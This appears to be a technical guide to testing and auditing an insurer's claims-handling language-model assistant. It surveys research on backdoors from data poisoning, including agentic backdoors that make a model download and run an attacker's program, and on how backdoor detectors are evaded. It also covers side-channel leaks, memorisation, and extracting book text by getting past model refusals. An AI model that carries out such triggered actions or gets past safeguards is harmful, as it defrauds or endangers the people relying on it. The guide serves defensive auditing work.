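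A wrapper can deal with much of this problem by converting equivalent characters to one standard form, removing invisible ones and passing the same cleaned text to the filter and the model. Standard conversion doesn't merge a Cyrillic "а" with a Latin "a", so look-alikes need a separate check. The wrapper also can't remove every invisible character, because some are necessary in languages such as Persian. Ordinary code should check any claim number that the model copies, because the model may have received it as irregular groups of digits. Retraining can repair undertrained tokens if the new text contains them often enough, but blocking the few that matter is simpler.

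### Long files

A model may accept a file of several hundred pages and still miss a clause in it. One likely reason is that a transformer divides its attention among all the tokens it has read, so a relevant sentence competes with more text in a longer file. The model finds a sentence more easily when that sentence shares words with the question, so a test that hides an odd sentence in a long text and asks for it almost word for word can overstate how well the model finds information in long files.

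*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find a fact in a long text without the help of matching words. The researchers hid one sentence in passages from books and asked a question that shared almost no words with it. For example, the sentence might say that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might ask which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model had to know that the opera house is in Dresden. The researchers kept the task the same and varied the length of the text and the position of the sentence. The developers of all 13 models claimed that their models could handle at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, about 24,000 English words, 11 of the models scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

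Newer models may do better, but a developer's advertised context length doesn't establish this. Position also explains only part of the problem. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy fell by between 13.9% and 85% as inputs grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information. Accuracy still fell when the added text was only blank space.

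The insurer can adapt this design with a single policy clause, such as one that excludes water damage if the home has been unoccupied for more than 30 days. In one version of the test, a customer writes that her home was "unoccupied for 60 days" when a pipe burst. In the other, she writes that she spent November to February with her sister in Spain and returned to a flooded kitchen. The correct answer is the same, but the second version shares almost no wording with the clause.

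The testers use files of 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens and place the clause at the start, a quarter of the way through, in the middle, three quarters of the way through or at the end. With two wordings, this makes 40 combinations. Testing 50 different claims in each combination takes 2,000 runs. Ordinary code can check whether the assistant answered "covered" or "not covered". The rest of each file should be real policy text that doesn't affect the answer.

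The test needs two controls. One leaves the clause out, to show whether the assistant is guessing from general knowledge of insurance. The other reverses the clause so that the damage is covered, because an assistant that rejects every claim would otherwise get a perfect score. With 50 claims per combination, an accuracy of 80% has a Wilson interval of about 67% to 89%, so testers should look for a consistent decline with length and ignore small differences between neighbouring positions.

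They should run the same claims through the complete assistant too. Retrieval can fail in the same way if it favours passages that share words with the e-mail. If the clause never reaches the model, the insurer needs to fix the retrieval rather than the model.

Retraining can do much about this weakness only if the developer has long training examples and plenty of computing power. A wrapper can help by selecting fewer passages or by asking the model to copy out the relevant clause before it answers. Du and colleagues found that the second method improved GPT-4o's results by up to 4% on one benchmark. The insurer can also restrict use by sending any claim with a file above the tested length to a member of staff. AISI Japan's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026) lists attacks that use specially written input to waste a system's computing time, and a length limit also helps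 against these.

### Leaks through reply size and timing

Encryption hides the words of a reply but usually not its length. Many chat services stream their replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Someone watching the network, such as an internet provider or another user of the same Wi-Fi, sees a series of encrypted packets. Their sizes reveal roughly how long each piece of text is, and the gaps between them reveal how quickly the model produced it. Replies on the same subject tend to have similar patterns of packet size and timing.

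*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a Microsoft study, measured this leak in 28 models. The researchers sent the models 100 differently worded questions about the legality of money laundering, mixed with thousands of unrelated questions. They trained a classifier to recognise the money laundering questions using only the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets. They estimated that if one conversation in 10,000 was about money laundering, the classifier would find between 5% and 20% of those conversations for many models, without flagging any others. These projections come from a laboratory test with one main subject, and real conversations are more varied.

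OpenAI responded by adding a field of random text, varying in length, to its streamed replies to disguise the size of each piece. Microsoft did the same in Azure and judged that the attack was no longer a practical risk there. Mistral and xAI also introduced protections. McDonald and Bar Or tested padding, token batching and dummy packets, and found that each made the attack less accurate but none stopped it completely.

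Response time can also leak information about other customers' prompts. A provider may store its processing of the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when the same text arrives again, which makes the second reply start sooner. If customers share this store, one customer can send a guess and learn from a fast reply that someone else recently sent the same text. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, detected such sharing at seven providers, including OpenAI.

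The claims assistant is less exposed than a chat service because it sends each e-mail whole. The risk would grow if the insurer added a web chat or moved the model to a supplier's servers. Rented computers can also leak data in other ways. AISI Japan lists attacks that recover a language model's input and output from the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, though the attacker needs access to that cache.

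To test a web chat, testers need two sets of invented conversations, perhaps 500 about injury claims and 5,000 about other matters. They record the encrypted traffic, train a simple classifier on part of it and test the classifier on the rest. As with an automatic grader, false alarms matter more when the subject is rare. If one conversation in 1,000 concerns an injury, and the classifier detects 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the others, about 92% of the conversations it flags will be false alarms. An eavesdropper interested in one particular customer could still learn something from a flag.

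Retraining doesn't help, because the leak comes from the way the service delivers text. Padding and batching are wrappers that reduce it. The insurer can also turn off streaming. This hides the individual pieces, but the total length and time remain visible, and the customer has to wait for the whole reply. To prevent the caching leak, the insurer can ask the supplier to keep its stored prompts separate from those of other customers. It can test the separation by sending the same long text from two accounts and comparing the response times.

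## Auditing training data for deliberate corruption

An attacker can deliberately create weaknesses in a model by placing material in its training data, which is called data poisoning. The most worrying result is a backdoor, behaviour that the model learns in training and shows only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. The insurer needs to judge how likely its assistant is to have a backdoor and which checks could find one.

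### How poisoned examples create a backdoor

Suppose a dishonest claims handler adds 50 invented e-mails to the archive before the insurer fine-tunes its model. Each one mentions "the Heron agreement" and has a reply that approves a refund without checking the policy. The phrase is the best predictor of approval in these examples, so the model learns to associate the two. No genuine e-mail contains the phrase, so nothing in the rest of the archive corrects the association. The attacker can make the association more specific to the phrase by adding copies of the e-mails that omit it and have correct replies.

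Ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, so they measure only how the model behaves without it. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built roughly 800 backdoored models for testing detection methods, along with matching models trained on clean data. The backdoored models' average accuracy on four standard benchmarks stayed within roughly 2.5% of the clean models'. Scores on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, changed by up to 10%, falling for some backdoors and rising for others. Hughes and colleagues suggest watching this benchmark for signs of tampering. However, detecting the shift requires a clean version of the same model, and the insurer doesn't have one for its base model.

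A trigger does not have to be a fixed phrase. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) distinguishes triggers that insert a set string from those that depend on meaning or style. It also includes attacks in which an ordinary subject sets off the behaviour, so the attacker never has to alter the input. For example, one of the ToxScreen backdoors made models write negatively about a well-known businessman whenever a prompt concerned him. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which the trigger was a set of short strings spread over a conversation, or fine-tuning itself. A base model with this last kind of trigger could pass every test when the insurer downloaded it and still misbehave after fine-tuning.

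### Where the poison can enter

Developers collect most of a base model's training text from the public web, where anyone can write. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would affect about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training dataset. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) identifies public comment and discussion sections as a much wider route for planting text. Developers filter web text before using it, so the paper also introduces HALFLIFE, a method for estimating whether planted text would survive the crawling and filtering.

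Fine-tuning data is a smaller target, but it affects refund decisions more directly. The insurer's handlers wrote the archived replies, so a customer cannot simply add an approval to one. But Fendley and colleagues describe "clean label" attacks, in which every poisoned example has a correct answer. A group of customers could put the same odd phrase in many small, valid claims. The handlers would rightly approve them, and the model might learn that the phrase itself earns approval.

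Attackers can also corrupt a model through human ratings. Developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers and then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. A dishonest rater could favour bad answers whenever a trigger appears, and Souly and colleagues cite experiments showing that such attacks are feasible. The insurer would be exposed to these attacks if it trained later versions of the assistant on customers' ratings of its replies.

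Someone who publishes a model for download controls all of its training, not just a few documents. Fendley and colleagues call an attack from this position model poisoning. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that such an attacker could use reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful results) to restore the ordinary performance lost during poisoning without weakening the backdoor. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) concerns backdoors that make an agent send users' data out through its tools. The claims assistant's e-mail tool could be used this way.

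### The 250-document result

Researchers used to describe the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. Larger models train on more text, so a fixed percentage means more poisoned documents, and the attack appears to get harder as models grow. Souly and colleagues tested whether the percentage or the number of documents matters. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random positions. They trained 72 models in total, repeating each of 24 combinations of these settings three times from different random starting points.

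Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The model was supposed to learn to write gibberish after the trigger and normally otherwise. The researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text had noticeably deteriorated by that point.

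With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 100 documents the attack failed. The largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and it gave them no extra protection. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. In the largest corpus, the share was:

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%

That is about one token in 620,000. For the 600-million-parameter model on its standard 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035%.

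Two smaller experiments gave similar results. In one, the researchers resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success. For the insurer, adding more genuine e-mails to its archive would therefore not make the poisoned ones less effective.

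The main experiment has considerable limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, more useful for disruption than for theft. The largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones, so applying the result to those is an extrapolation, even if the trend was flat. The researchers also placed the documents directly in the corpus, whereas an attacker has to get them there and past the developer's filters. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The result is good evidence that a large corpus gives no protection by itself, but it doesn't establish that 250 documents would be enough for a useful attack.

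### From gibberish to a harmful action

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives that later training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, at most 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that works through a computer's command line. Each model first imitated good answers, then learned which of two answers people preferred, and finally earned rewards for completing command-line tasks. The attack succeeded if the finished agent wrote a command that would download a program from the attacker's site and run it.

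The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare sequence of characters, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the company name "anthropic", which a user's own request might well include. They also wrote the poisoned documents in two styles. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant answers the trigger with the command. Others looked like changelogs, forum answers or manuals and stated as fact that the trigger calls for the command.

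The factual statements worked much better. For each test prompt, the researchers ran the agent 32 times and counted a success if at least one run produced the command:

| Model size | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

With imitation conversations, the 4-billion-parameter model reached only 3.2% and 0%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the statements teach the model something it treats as knowledge, which later training on conversations doesn't contradict. The clean training after the first stage barely changed the file-path backdoor's rate, from 92.0% to 92.7%. Without a trigger, poisoned models wrote the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and models with no poison never wrote it, so the backdoor came from the poison and depended on the trigger.

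Counting the best of 32 runs makes the attack look more reliable than it is on a single try. A best-of-32 rate of 92.7% is compatible with an average success rate as low as 8% per run, and 10.5% with one as low as 0.35%. Even these per-run rates are serious for an agent that encounters the trigger many times a day.

The attack also took much more poison than the gibberish experiment. At 0.1%, the corpus contained about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as the 250 that produced gibberish. The researchers tried smaller amounts only with the rare string and the 4-billion-parameter model, training one model at each level. The attack succeeded 20.0% of the time in the comparable run at 0.1%, 0.8% with a tenth as much poison, and 1.4% with 2,500 documents. Success was probably higher at 2,500 documents than at a tenth of the poison only by chance, but the drop from 20% is clear. A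 near-constant number of documents may be enough to plant a simple behaviour, but this experiment gives no reason to expect the same for an action that has to survive later training.

The claims assistant has no command line, so this backdoor could not harm the insurer. An attacker who wanted to steal refunds by poisoning the base model would have had to anticipate a refund tool that didn't exist when the developer collected the text. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned text can plant behaviour that adapts to its circumstances. Until someone tests that, the insurer's own archive is a more likely source of fraudulent refunds than a stranger's web pages.

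### Checking the data itself

An owner who has the training data can examine it directly. A provenance record lists where each example came from, who wrote it and who has changed it since. Checking this record requires no assumption about the trigger, because an e-mail with no matching customer or claim is suspicious whatever it contains. The check relies on an honest record, though, and e-mails from an attacker who sends real claims would pass it.

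Filtering removes examples that look suspicious, such as near-duplicates, strange strings or text from untrusted sites. Its detection rate depends on what the attacker wrote. Hu and colleagues point out that their factual statements read like ordinary prose and that the file path contains nothing odd. Even a very good filter may leave enough poison for an attack to work. One that caught 99% of their 500,000 documents would leave 5,000, twice as many as in their smallest test.

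The insurer can run a more specific check on its fine-tuning set because it knows a thief would want the model to approve payments. For each phrase that occurs in several e-mails, a program can count how often the reply approved a payment. Suppose handlers approved 60% of all requests. If an unrelated phrase occurs in 30 e-mails, the probability that all 30 led to approval is 0.6^30, or about one in 4.5 million. If it occurs in only 10, the probability is 0.6%, so among 100,000 such phrases about 600 would look suspicious by chance.

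The check would therefore find the Heron agreement easily but would be less reliable at finding smaller attacks. Some harmless phrases, such as a mention of an enclosed receipt, will also be associated with approval for good reasons, so a person has to read the results. An honest handler's repeated mistake could leave the same pattern as an attack. The check would miss a trigger that depends on the subject or style of an e-mail.

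Reading a random sample is a useful supplement. If 50 of 5,000 e-mails are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 200 has an 87% chance of seeing at least one, although he may not recognise it as poisoned.

### Searching the model for a backdoor

The insurer cannot examine the base model's training data, so it has to look for signs of poisoning in the model. Three methods from 2026 do this, each with different requirements for the tester. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the trigger from the model files. The most successful method in ToxScreen tries a long list of possible triggers. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) compares a model's answers before and after fine-tuning.

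| Method | What the tester needs | Detection | False alarms | Assumption about the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance records and filtering | Training data and its history | No general rate | No general rate | None for records; filters expect unusual text |
| Trigger reconstruction, Bullwinkel and colleagues | Model files only | 36 of 41 models with a fixed reply; 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models | A fixed phrase that the model has memorised |
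| Token look-up, Hughes and colleagues | The model, a known unwanted behaviour and prompts that test for it | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 configurations | No overall rate; on one model, 97% of random tokens also produced the behaviour | A trigger that is on the list |
| Before-and-after comparison, Sun and colleagues | Queries to both versions, token probabilities and a list of tasks | Correct task named for 56 of 108 poisoned models | 1 of 30 clean models | No trigger phrase, but the affected task must be on the list |

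The detection rates in the table are not comparable with one another, because each group tested its method on different backdoors.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, rely on the tendency of models to memorise poisoned examples. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 outputs, which often include fragments of training text.
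2. It finds strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and ranks them by their effect on the model. With a real trigger, the model largely ignores the question, its output becomes more predictable and its reply differs from the normal one.
4. It compares full replies with and without each of the ten best candidates, and flags the model if one of them changes the replies enough.

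The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the behaviour. It raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 13 clean models, so the true rate could be as high as 23%. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same reply.

Other researchers report less favourable results. Sun and colleagues found that the released scanner flagged two of four models with explicit triggers, and none of 18 models in which a type of task, rather than a phrase, activated the behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a simpler version of the first step on a backdoor triggered by obsessive writing about Harry Potter, and only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor.

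Hughes and colleagues assume that the tester knows which behaviour to worry about. Their look-up inserts about 24,000 tokens, one at a time, into roughly 150 test prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the behaviour appears. One search therefore takes about 3.6 million prompts. The insurer could do the same with test claims and count unjustified refunds.

The ranking in that study probably overstates how well the method works. The researchers included the planted trigger in the list and inserted every candidate at the position where the trigger had been in training. An insurer would know neither the trigger nor its position. Some models also misbehaved after many unrelated tokens. On one of them, the typical unrelated token led to harmful answers on 53% of prompts, so the real trigger barely stood out. Also measuring how each token affects the model's internal calculations removed most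 of these false leads. The researchers tried methods that use gradients to construct a trigger too, but these never recovered the planted one and instead found nonsense text that bypasses a model's refusals in general.

Sun and colleagues' method suits the insurer better because the insurer has both the base and fine-tuned versions of its model. The method measures how far the two versions' token probabilities differ on each of 141 tasks and selects the three with the largest differences. It then looks for words that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's replies to those tasks and in none of the base model's. Sun and colleagues trained their test models on 1,000 harmless examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. Many of the 108 attacks were weak, but in the 53 where the planted content appeared in at least 60% of replies, the method identified the correct task 45 times.

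The method raised one false alarm among 30 clean models, which gives a Wilson interval of about 0.6% to 17% for the false-alarm rate. When the researchers removed the affected task from the list, the method missed 100 of the 108 poisoned models. An attacker also evaded it by rotating among five names for the same thing. Testers of the claims assistant would have to compare tool requests as well as replies, since a backdoor that approves refunds might not change the wording of replies. The comparison also cannot reveal poison in the base model, because both versions would share it.

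### What to do about the claims assistant

The insurer can keep its base model, but it should treat the model as unverified and never release money on the model's output alone. It should run Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner on the base model and again after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning could itself activate a backdoor. If the scanner finds a phrase that reliably changes the model's behaviour, the insurer should choose another model. A clean result is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. If half of all backdoors used a fixed phrase and a fixed reply, and the scanner caught 88% of those and none of the others, it would still miss 56% of backdoors.

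Most of the effort should go into the fine-tuning set, which the insurer controls and a refund thief has more reason to attack. The insurer should freeze the archive's contents before training, record who wrote and changed each example, and limit who can edit it. It can then run the phrase check, read a sample, and compare the model before and after fine-tuning on its own tasks, such as refund requests and changes of address. If it finds poison, it should delete the affected examples and fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model. Further training of the poisoned copy might leave a backdoor in place, as several kinds of safety training did in Anthropic's experiments, which Microsoft cites.

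These checks could all miss a well-chosen trigger. Hu and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run, since a backdoor can cause harm only through an action, whatever the trigger. The insurer could use ordinary code to check each refund against the policy, the recorded payee and the customer's recent payments. This would block an unjustified refund for the Heron agreement even if nobody at the insurer had noticed the phrase.

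## Auditing training data for errors, shortcuts and private information

Training data can cause weaknesses even when nobody has tampered with it. The handlers who wrote the insurer's old replies sometimes misread a policy, some of their decisions followed patterns that no longer hold, and their e-mails contain customers' private details. The insurer should audit its test cases as well as its fine-tuning e-mails, because faults in the test cases distort every measurement of the assistant.

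### Wrong labels

A label is the answer that a dataset records as correct. In the archive, the handler's decision to pay, refuse or refer a claim is the label for the customer's e-mail.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. An algorithm flagged suspicious examples, and five paid workers checked each one, except in the two largest sets, where they checked a sample. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, which put the error rate at 3.3% or more overall and about 6% for ImageNet. Experts then checked some ImageNet photographs that the algorithm had not flagged and found problems with 16% of them, although in more than half of these cases the only problem was that the photograph showed two things that both had a valid label.

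Correcting the labels left the ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged. But on the mislabelled images alone, the model ranked last by the original labels ranked first by the corrected ones. A likely reason is that larger models had learned to reproduce systematic mistakes. The small ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled images rose from about 3% to 9%. An archive of hurried claims decisions could easily contain that many errors.

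The algorithm is called confident learning, and Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) describe it in a paper of that name. The insurer could apply it in three steps:

1. Train a classifier on four fifths of the e-mails and use it to predict the decisions in the remaining fifth. Repeat this until every e-mail has a prediction from a classifier that never saw it.
2. For each decision, take the e-mails with that label and average the probability that the classifier gave to it. This average is the decision's threshold. Suppose it is 0.9 for "pay" and 0.6 for "refer".
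3. Flag an e-mail if the most probable decision to reach its own threshold differs from the label.

The label on an e-mail marked "pay" would be suspicious if the classifier gave "refer" a probability of 0.65. The same probability for "pay" would not cast doubt on a "refer" label, because the classifier is usually much surer than that when "pay" is right.

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a mistake depends on the correct decision and not on the contents of the e-mail. The solicitor habit breaks this assumption. If the habit was common enough, the classifier would learn it and flag nothing. The method is therefore useful for finding isolated slips, but to find a shared habit, someone has to compare decisions with the written rules.

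### Wrong answers in language-model benchmarks

When many models take the same test, stronger models usually do better than weaker ones on hard questions, but they do worse on questions with a wrong answer key because they give the right answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) searched for this pattern in the answers of 114 models to almost 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. Of the 874 questions it flagged, 81% had a wrong answer or no single defensible one, compared with 3% of the rest. These percentages are approximate because a language model made the final judgement on which answers were wrong. Some of the errors came from older datasets that the benchmarks' developers had reused without checking.

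In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had experts check 5,700 questions from MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, and estimated that 6.49% of all its questions were faulty. Of the virology questions checked, 57% were faulty. After they removed these, one model rose from 16th place in virology to joint first. It had trailed the leader by only about three questions, so the change in rank makes the effect look larger than it was.

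Newer benchmarks have similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a programming test that the company had recommended. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 tasks (34% of the benchmark) broken, while a parallel review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post about a separate audit, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

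Part of the disagreement comes from how strict the reviewers are. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged 450 suspicious pairs in a dataset of human preferences between answers. One AI model confirmed 191 as errors, but models from three providers all confirmed only 38. The insurer should therefore have two handlers judge each flagged e-mail separately and discuss any they disagree on.

Label errors often have little effect on how models rank. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that correcting the labels on a set of difficult images changed accuracy more than rankings. But the insurer also needs to know how often its own assistant is wrong. If 5% of its test labels are wrong, an assistant that makes the right decision 98% of the time will score about 93%, so its measured error rate will be more than three times its true rate.

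### Shortcuts

A model can also score well by learning a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in its training data but has nothing to do with the task. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied one by training a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% had a pneumonia label, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. A second network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time, so the first could have scored much better by recognising the hospital.

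The researchers scored the pneumonia network by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| New X-rays from both training hospitals together | 0.931 |
| Same test, ranking X-rays by hospital alone | 0.861 |
| Mount Sinai X-rays only | 0.805 |
| NIH X-rays only | 0.733 |
| X-rays from Indiana, a new site | 0.815 |

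The network did much worse on data from either hospital alone, where recognising the hospital was no help, than on data from both combined. A tester could therefore have suspected a shortcut without any data from Indiana.

Zech and colleagues then made the cue useless by training on data with equal pneumonia rates at both hospitals. The gap in scores between the familiar hospitals and Indiana was no longer statistically significant. When they made the rate ten times higher at one hospital, the score rose at the familiar hospitals but not at Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the balanced test could have missed a modest gap. The experiment is still better evidence of a shortcut than the original comparison, because the researchers changed only the rates.

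Models for detecting COVID-19 had the same problem. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that they lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) suggests that such models may use differences in X-ray machines and patient positioning as cues.

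The claims assistant could learn a shortcut from brokers' e-mails. Suppose brokers check claims before forwarding them, so handlers approved 95% of claims with a broker's footer and 60% of the others. The model may learn to approve claims because of the footer. To test this, the insurer can remove the footer from 200 old e-mails and add it to 200 others, changing nothing else. If the decisions change more often than they do when testers rerun the same e-mail, the assistant relies on the footer. Testing the assistant on e-mails from a new broker can expose a shortcut even if nobody has guessed the cue, but a drop in accuracy would not show which cue caused it.

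### Test cases in the training data

If test cases or close copies of them are in the training data, the model can recall answers instead of working them out. This is called test leakage, and it makes the score too high. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for leakage in that benchmark, whose tasks come from public software projects. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task with its reference solution and had it spend up to 15 turns trying to get three models from different companies to reproduce details. All three reproduced the reference solution or the exact wording of some tasks. OpenAI used another model to check whether GPT-5 had given the details away. The search showed that leakage had occurred but did not measure how many points it added to the scores.

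Faulty test cases can help reveal leakage, because a model that has not seen the answers is less likely to agree with the wrong ones. Land and Bikel found that one model, Skywork-Reward V2, agreed with 78% of the wrong answers they detected, compared with 38% for similar models. They consider leakage a possible cause, but the developers might also have tuned the model too closely to the benchmark.

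Leakage, like label errors, may not change how models rank. *BenchMarker* (2026) checked 12 benchmarks and removed the questions it judged to have leaked, which left the ranking of ten models unchanged. Badly written questions, however, moved models by up to two places.

In the insurer's archive, leakage would mostly come from long correspondence. If engineers split the e-mails at random, a customer's first message could end up in the training set and her reminder in the test set. Suppose 200 of 500 test e-mails concern claims that also appear in the training set, and the assistant handles 98% of these correctly but only 85% of the others. The overall score is 90.2%, but 85% is the better estimate of how it will perform on new claims. The insurer should put all e-mails about one customer in the same set, as Zech and colleagues did with patients at the two training hospitals. It should then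 search for long passages that appear in both sets, ignoring standard wording.

An assistant can also look up the answers during a test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models copied solutions to SWE-bench Pro tasks from the projects' change histories. The claims database poses the same risk because it records how each old claim ended. The test copy should therefore contain only what the database held when the customer's e-mail arrived.

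### When the policy changes

Even a sound test set goes out of date when the cases a model receives, or their correct answers, change. Researchers call this change distribution shift. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* explains that developers often overlook this shift because their test cases come from the same source as their training data.

Suppose that in April the insurer relaxes its water-damage exclusion to apply only after a home has been empty for more than 60 days, instead of 30. A customer whose home was empty for 45 days should now be covered. Retrieval gives the assistant the new clause, but it may still refuse the claim because it learned to refuse such claims from hundreds of old replies. The old test set would count that refusal as correct, so the assistant's score would stay the same even though its decisions had become worse.

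A monthly check can catch many such changes. A handler takes 200 random e-mails from the past month and decides what the assistant should have done with each, without seeing what it did. If the assistant normally gets 4% of e-mails wrong, the check should find about eight errors. The insurer could investigate whenever there are 15 or more, which would happen by chance in about 1.5% of months, or once every five or six years. If the error rate doubled to 8%, the check would detect the change in the first month 64% of the time and within two months 87% of the time.

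The check is weak for rare claims. If only 2% of e-mails concern empty homes, the sample would contain about four, and errors on all four might not raise an alarm. Whenever policy wording changes, the insurer should also test about 50 claims that the new clause affects and correct any labels that depended on the previous wording. It should also remove or correct outdated replies in the fine-tuning set, or the next version will learn them again.

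### Memorised text

Fine-tuning can leave customers' details in the model's weights, and the model might then reproduce them in a reply. Restricting what the database login can access would not prevent this, because the details come from the weights rather than from retrieval.

Each repetition of a passage in training makes its tokens more probable. Small increases per token can make the whole passage much more probable, because its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of 50 tokens has a 90% probability, the model writes the full passage about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per token, this rises to about 61%. Earlier research summarised in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) consistently found that verbatim copying increases with repetition and model size. Personal details may follow a different pattern, since *Unintended Memorization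 of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that how often a detail appeared in the fine-tuning data was a poor predictor of whether it leaked.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured memorisation by giving a model 50 tokens from a book and calculating the probability that it would continue with the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%. As a control, they ran the test on books published after the models were trained, and only copyright notices and popular quotations met the threshold.

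A test of 14 models on 200 books found that most models had memorised little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B was an exception. At a probability of 1% or more, 91% of the first Harry Potter book was extractable from it, although it had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from the whole collection of books. An average can therefore be almost useless for judging the risk to one author or customer. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that average scores on membership tests, which are used to infer whether an example was in the training data, can hide leakage from individual records.

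Production models' safeguards against such copying do not always work. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked four models to continue books from their opening lines. They recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter book almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around refusals by Claude and GPT-4.1, but not by the other two. Most attempts, across eleven copyrighted books, recovered 10% or less. They used different settings for each model, so the figures are not a ranking, and all four models are now old. A famous book also appears in many places online, unlike a customer's e-mail.

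The insurer can measure its own risk in a trial run of fine-tuning. It adds 30 invented customers to the data, each with a random eight-digit policy number. Ten of these records appear once, ten appear five times and ten appear twenty times. After training, testers give the model the text that precedes each number and calculate the probability it assigns to the correct digits. If the model had memorised nothing, that probability would be about one in 100 million, which testers can confirm with invented numbers that were never in the data. They should also ask for the numbers in ordinary e-mails, because *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites evidence that verbatim copying does not reliably predict what a direct question will reveal.

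### Reducing memorisation

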